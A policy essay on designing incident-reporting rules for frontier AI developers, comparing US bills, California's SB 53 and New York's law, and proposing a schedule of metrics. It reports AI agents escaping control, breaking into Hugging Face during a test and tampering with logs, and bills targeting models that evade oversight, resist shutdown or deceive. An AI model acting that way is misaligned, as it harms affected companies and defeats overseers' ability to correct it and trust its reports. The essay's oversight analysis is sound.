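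Whistleblowers provide leads on events that matching misses because they hurt nobody outside the company. But no one can plan when a whistleblower will come forward. Cross-check had been running for years before Haugen left with the documents, and at a small developer, only a handful of people might know about a given incident.

Penalties work only in combination with another check. Suppose a developer expects an honest report to cost it $5 million, mostly through a delayed release, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that New York's office would find out if it kept quiet. If caught, it bears the same $5 million plus a $1 million fine, New York's maximum for a first violation. Silence then costs $1.2 million on average, against $5 million for reporting, though many companies would report anyway because the law requires it. To make the two costs equal, the state would need either a fine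 of $20 million or a five-in-six chance of discovery.

Penalties for false reports also work only if the reports must include statements specific enough to be false. Prosecutors could point to the part of NHTSA's form that required Cruise to describe what happened after the crash. California's form requires nothing that specific, so a developer could leave out an agent's tampering with its logs without writing anything untrue.

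### Why collect self-reports at all

One reason to keep collecting companies' figures is that, as with AI agents, only the companies can see most of the events. This holds even if a regulator reasonably wonders, after Honda and Cruise, whether to trust the figures at all. NHTSA, for example, could not have listed the injury claims that Honda received from its own customers.

Reports also give the overseer claims it can challenge. NHTSA's staff suspected Honda because two sets of the company's own figures did not match. Cruise faced a criminal charge because it had put an incomplete account in writing. Without a duty to report, both companies could legally have kept quiet.

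Self-reported figures can be informative even when they are imperfect. The NRC's indicators separated the best plants from the worst. NHTSA's staff said the most useful early-warning material was the detailed field reports, in which some carmakers included a technician's analysis of the fault and its cause. These reports were far better than the coded totals, which the companies also supplied.

The best argument against self-reports is that processing them can take up the time needed to check them. NHTSA staff made fewer requests for the documents behind the figures because their workload grew. AI oversight bodies have much less excuse for not checking. An office that asked each of a dozen frontier developers for the records behind one figure every quarter would make 48 requests a year, about twice as many as NHTSA averaged in its better period.

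## Writing the reporting requirement

An office can ask for the records behind a figure only if a law or rule entitles it to the figure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares how nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams, railways and pharmaceuticals, wrote such rules, and identifies seven choices that a drafter has to make.

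| Choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outside experts; government or private recipients | Frontier developers and the public, to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, situation (a hazard that has met the outside world), near miss, harm | Mostly harm |
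| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsory for frontier models |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | Some sharing, yearly totals, penalties |

Wei and Heim did not assess whether reporting is worth its cost, and they left out attacks on AI systems, such as model theft.

### Who reports, and to whom

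Who should receive the reports depends on the goal. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. They suggest building several systems, each with one goal. In the cases they studied, regulators usually run compulsory reporting by companies, while agencies without regulatory powers run the systems meant for learning.

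They also mention that regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make them look bad. This matters for any law that has one department both approve models and collect incident reports. If the department approves a model in March and the model's agents break into a hospital's network in May, the report is evidence of the department's own mistake. A drafter could require that a copy also go to a second body that had no part in the approval.

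The developer is the obvious party to report, but others will know things it doesn't. In the longer 2025 version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed.

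For frontier AI, the best second reporter may be an outside evaluator. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. An evaluator whom the developer pays would still have a reason to keep quiet, but it would itself be breaking the law by doing so.

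The reporting duty should also apply to the company rather than to each model. Otherwise a law can cover a company such as Anthropic but miss incidents involving most of its models, as SB 53 probably does. Drafters can avoid this by requiring a company that has trained at least one frontier model to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models.

### Compulsion and anonymity

The success of NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation has been hard to repeat in rail. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system for close calls, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it did little good. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because they compete fiercely and the industry has almost no unions to help run such a scheme. They also warn that a very friendly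 relationship between developers and the government could weaken oversight.

There is better evidence for mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US database of problems with drugs and medical devices, because the law requires them to. Another study found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to the state's Attorney General, possibly because the requirement deterred careless practices.

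That study also shows how an exemption can fail. Some states excused companies from reporting a breach if the stolen data was encrypted. Companies then didn't report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. The closest equivalent in AI laws is the exemption for behaviour during tests, which needs to end when an agent leaves the test.

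Anonymity is worth offering to individuals, but it can't work for companies when the requirement covers only a dozen of them. An engineer who thinks a report left something out needs a way to tell the office without the employer knowing. In most of the compulsory systems Wei and Heim examined, the company's identity is either public or known to the recipient.

### Follow-up, publication and revision

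A drafter also has to decide what the recipient must do with a report. SB 53 requires Cal OES only to review it. CSET recommends an independent agency that would find the root causes of significant AI incidents and propose changes, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. Wei and Heim attribute the cooperation that board gets to its lack of regulatory power and its willingness to let companies and outside experts take part.

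Publication also creates a risk that companies will redact too much. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main U.S. House bill on frontier AI, addresses this sensibly. It lets developers redact their public reports to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain each redaction, keep the removed text for five years and send the Commerce Department a complete copy. Officials can then check whether a company is protecting a trade secret or hiding something embarrassing.

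The same bill handles revision badly. An official would have to review the compute threshold at least every two years and take account of better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it, but could only raise it. The sponsors may want to avoid burdening small companies, but the revenue and spending thresholds already prevent most of that burden.

Metrics also need revising. METR's time horizon was a useful comparison but became unreliable within a few months, as models became too capable for its tasks to measure well. A statute that named it would soon have been out of date. Legislators can write into law the decision a metric informs and the type of evidence required, and let the agency choose the test by rule. Each metric could expire after two years unless the agency renews it. When the agency replaces a metric, it should collect the old and new versions side by side for at least one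 reporting period, so that a change of definition isn't mistaken for a change in risk.

### Few reports or many

Drafters disagree most about how much to require. The Frontier Model Forum wants a small number of precise triggers, tied to specific harms or thresholds, and would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. The best case for this is that an oversight office that can't follow up a serious report doesn't benefit from a hundred minor ones. Companies also interpret vague triggers differently, so the totals can't be compared. Wei and Heim note that when the rules for reporting vehicle defects were unclear, some carmakers denied that problems were safety-related, and one later recalled its cars for the fault it had disputed.

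The case for broad reporting is that serious harm is rare and the events that precede it are common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. An office that received reports only of major harm would miss nearly all of these incidents and might not learn of a hazard until it had seriously harmed a patient.

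Suppose frontier developers have ten harmful incidents a year and 300 near misses for each, although nobody knows whether hospital ratios like this apply to AI. Reading the 3,000 near-miss reports at two hours each would take 6,000 hours, or a year's work for three to four people. Spending 100 hours following up on each of one in twenty reports would take another 15,000 hours, or about nine more people. A state could staff the reading, but staffing the follow-up would be much harder.

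CSET proposes combining three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, anyone could voluntarily report others, and the public, journalists and watchdog groups could file their own accounts. One government authority would set minimum requirements for all three channels so that reports from different sectors share a format. CSET found gaps in reporting systems that relied on only one or two of these channels.

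The combination is right, but for frontier AI the voluntary channel will probably be weak inside the developers, where it matters most. The railway example suggests that few developers would volunteer near misses, and outsiders would not notice most of them. Wei and Heim observe that near-miss reporting is usually voluntary but could be compulsory, and that experts agree it should not lead to punishment. A compulsory quarterly log, with one line per near miss, would show the office the pattern without thousands of formal reports. The Forum's objection would then apply only to urgent reports, where its argument for narrow triggers is strongest.

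A simple legal provision can also address the Forum's worry about peer-to-peer sharing. Telling another developer about a weakness would neither trigger a report nor count as an admission, as long as any incident behind it is logged.

### The bills in Congress

No federal law requires frontier developers to report incidents, but three House bills from the summer of 2026 would. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in June by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has the narrowest subject. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, as did the AI Kill Switch Act, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes. The FRONTIER column below is based on the bill as introduced.

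| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Moran | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Lieu (D) and Moran (R) |
| Covered | Developers and models that the Commerce Secretary designates, by capability or other thresholds | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million the year before |
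| What to report | Evasion of oversight, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | Theft or alteration of weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception | Incidents outside red-teaming or other structured testing |
| Deadline | 7 days, less if harm is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours, to the police, if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Department of Homeland Security |
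| Highest penalty | $2 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| Covers the Hugging Face break-in? | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Status | In committee | In committee | In committee |

The Kill Switch Act would not cover the Hugging Face break-in, even though Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, and the break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

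The FRONTIER Act uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident, but drops the requirement that a stolen model or a loss of control injure someone before it counts. That change would probably have made the 2026 escapes reportable. The first report would contain about as little information as California's, although the official in charge could add fields by regulation. Large developers would also send a quarterly summary of risks from internal use.

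Moran's bill is the most ambitious in what it would make developers report. A developer would have seven days to report after it knows, or reasonably believes, that a model has tried to evade oversight, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission. Behaviour that a test deliberately elicits is exempt only if the model is not in use outside testing and the behaviour doesn't suggest that the model would act the same way in use. OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face test prompted its agents to hack, but the test didn't prompt them to attack a real company.

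The bill also has a near-miss clause, which covers serious events that only luck prevented. If a model gave a would-be attacker real help with a biological weapon and the attacker then lost interest, the developer would have to report it. The clause would not apply if the developer's own safeguard stopped the attacker. This exclusion reduces the number of reports, but an office would also want to know how often only the last safeguard stopped an attacker.

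Moran's bill is weakest where it treats capabilities as events. It requires a report when a model has capabilities that could materially speed up serious cyberattacks or the making of weapons. The strongest models of late 2026 arguably all do, so each release could start a seven-day reporting period. The start of that period would be hard to date because a capability doesn't occur at a particular moment. Capability findings would fit better in a scheduled report before internal use begins.

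Two later proposals concentrate on permission to build or release models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in the Senate, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on licensed private organisations to test it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI Act outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

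These proposals would need different figures from those an incident law needs. The main one under MONITOR is the capability finding, which has to arrive before release. SAFE would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to set and keep to limits on either capability growth or the inputs to development, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. CAISI couldn't enforce a limit on capability growth without a capability index whose tests and baseline stay fixed, or the oversight requirement without some measure of how much of the agents' work people check. Companies would then face legal limits on numbers they calculate themselves, which would give them a strong incentive to choose flattering ones.

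Both also depend on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the pre-release test in a similar proposal would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, the government might do the testing itself faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

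None of the five proposals is likely to become law in its present form. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump resists anything that might hold the industry back and has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

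### When a federal report can replace a state one

Under California's SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter and it is meant to address catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to Cal OES that it will follow the federal rule, meeting that rule counts as complying with California's reporting requirement, and breaking it counts as violating SB 53. New York's act also allows for equivalent federal reporting.

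The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test in both states, because its triggers are broader and its 72-hour deadline matches New York's. Moran's seven-day deadline is short enough for California but more than twice as long as New York allows.

California can accept a federal reporting rule as equivalent even if that rule doesn't require reports to be sent to the state. If developers switched to a federal portal, Cal OES could have no reports to review or include in its yearly summary to the Legislature. A drafter can prevent this by requiring the federal agency to forward a copy, or by accepting the federal form only when the developer also files it with the state. The FRONTIER Act would partly address the problem by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, but that option wouldn't cover Cal OES.

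Under pre-emption, a federal law overrides a state's law whether or not the state agrees. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in incident reporting, risk transparency and audits. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand. Anthropic's draft would override some state reporting laws. A single national rule is cheaper for companies to follow, but if only one office received the reports, no other office would notice if it stopped reading them.

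### Burden, secrets and liability

Companies have a fair complaint about duplicate reporting requirements. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 of them, according to Wei and Heim. A common form and equivalence rules deal with most of this duplication if governments also agree on definitions, because two forms that define "loss of control" differently need two legal reviews. Money is a smaller concern, since ten full-time staff at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or 0.6% of the $500 million in revenue at which the states' heavier duties begin. The time of the few researchers who understand the incidents is scarcer, and the only way to protect it is to keep the list of metrics short.

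**Trade secrets.** Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the audits and data sharing in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act could put companies' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The introduced bill lets a developer restrict its compliance auditors' notes and require them to read sensitive material on its premises. These limits and redactions from public reports answer most of the objection to disclosure, but they don't help a company that doesn't want the government itself to know how it trains models.

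**Security.** The best protection against theft is for the office never to hold the sensitive material. The developer can keep complete logs and test details for inspection and send the office only the figures. But Moran's bill would have the Commerce Secretary inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of every report, and under the FRONTIER Act, reports could go to the attorney general of every state that opts in. Each extra recipient gives thieves another system to break into, and a notice that a report exists would serve most recipients as well as the report itself.

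The most serious objection is that liability can discourage companies from looking for problems. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Other research found that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. This is worse than a vague report because it leaves nothing to inspect.

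Moran's bill sets very broad limits on how reports can be used. No court or agency could use a report against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty, and no government could use the information to regulate the company. Officials could still act on it to prevent harm, and a victim could still sue using evidence obtained elsewhere, but when an incident happens inside the developer, there is often no other evidence. The SAFE draft would instead make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would give companies a strong reason to prevent such actions, but also a reason not to document them.

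Limiting how reports can be used removes one reason to avoid looking for incidents. To make people look, a drafter also needs to require a minimum period for keeping agents' logs and regular staged incidents. With both requirements in place, protection could be limited to near misses, as it is in aviation.

### A specimen schedule

The table below illustrates how these choices fit together. No government has adopted it, and the deadlines are starting points. It assumes three recipients: an emergency office, a learning body that cannot punish, and a regulator with the power to inspect. An adviser to lawmakers receives the one score it needs directly and gets totals from the other three for everything else.

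| Metric | Decision it serves | Recipient | Timing | Required context | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert: an agent has entered a system without permission or escaped control, or somebody has taken model weights | Whom to warn, and how to stop it | Emergency office, and the operator of the affected system | 24 hours if the danger continues, otherwise 72 | Model version, systems reached, whether it is still running, a contact; each fact marked known, estimated or unknown | Compare with what affected operators report |
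| 2. Follow-up on each alert: cause, and dates of the event, detection and recognition | What to tell other developers; whether to investigate | Learning body and regulator | 60 days after the alert | Safeguard that failed, similar events, how far back the logs go | Read the raw logs |
| 3. Near misses, by type | Which weaknesses need a general warning | Learning body, with use limits | Quarterly | One line for each, and the number of alerts nobody reviewed | Random sample of internal alerts |
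| 4. Exposure: agent-hours and privileged actions | Whether incident rates are changing | Regulator | Quarterly | Split by test, internal and customer use, and by access to live systems | Compare with computing records |
| 5. Detection rate | Whether to inspect the monitoring | Regulator | Yearly, and after major changes to monitoring | Number and type of staged incidents, and who staged them | Outside testers stage some |
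| 6. Findings on dangerous capabilities | Which safeguards must be in place | Regulator | Before broad internal use, and before release | The evidence, the effort to draw out full ability, and what result would have changed the answer | An evaluator reruns selected tests |
| 7. Score on a common set of tests | Whether the legal definition still fits the frontier | Adviser to lawmakers | Twice a year | Same software for the old and new models; range of uncertainty; cheating | Part of the test stays secret |
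| 8. Compute by use, including internal agents | Whether to question or limit automated research | Regulator | Quarterly | Definitions of the categories, and any change in them | Audit against bills and accounts |
| 9. Share of agents' work needing review that people reviewed | Whether oversight is keeping up | Regulator | Quarterly | The rule for what needs review; defects found afterwards | Inspectors review a sample again |

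With a dozen developers, the scheduled rows other than capability findings would produce 228 filings a year. The four quarterly rows account for 192 of them, the twice-yearly score for 24 and the detection rate for 12. At a day each, one person would need about a working year to read them, not counting time spent checking the figures.

The table omits several familiar numbers because no recipient listed in it would act on them. Capital share duplicates row 8 with less precision, and staff estimates of their own productivity are too unreliable to base decisions on. Severity scores are omitted because trained reviewers disagree about them, so rows 1 and 2 cover facts about what happened instead.

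Row 6 would take the least work to adopt, since developers already write these findings for their own safety frameworks. Row 9 would take the most, because each company would first have to decide which of its agents' work a person must review. Outside checks could begin before any new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could start with rows 4 and 8, where the company's own bills and computing records already exist.
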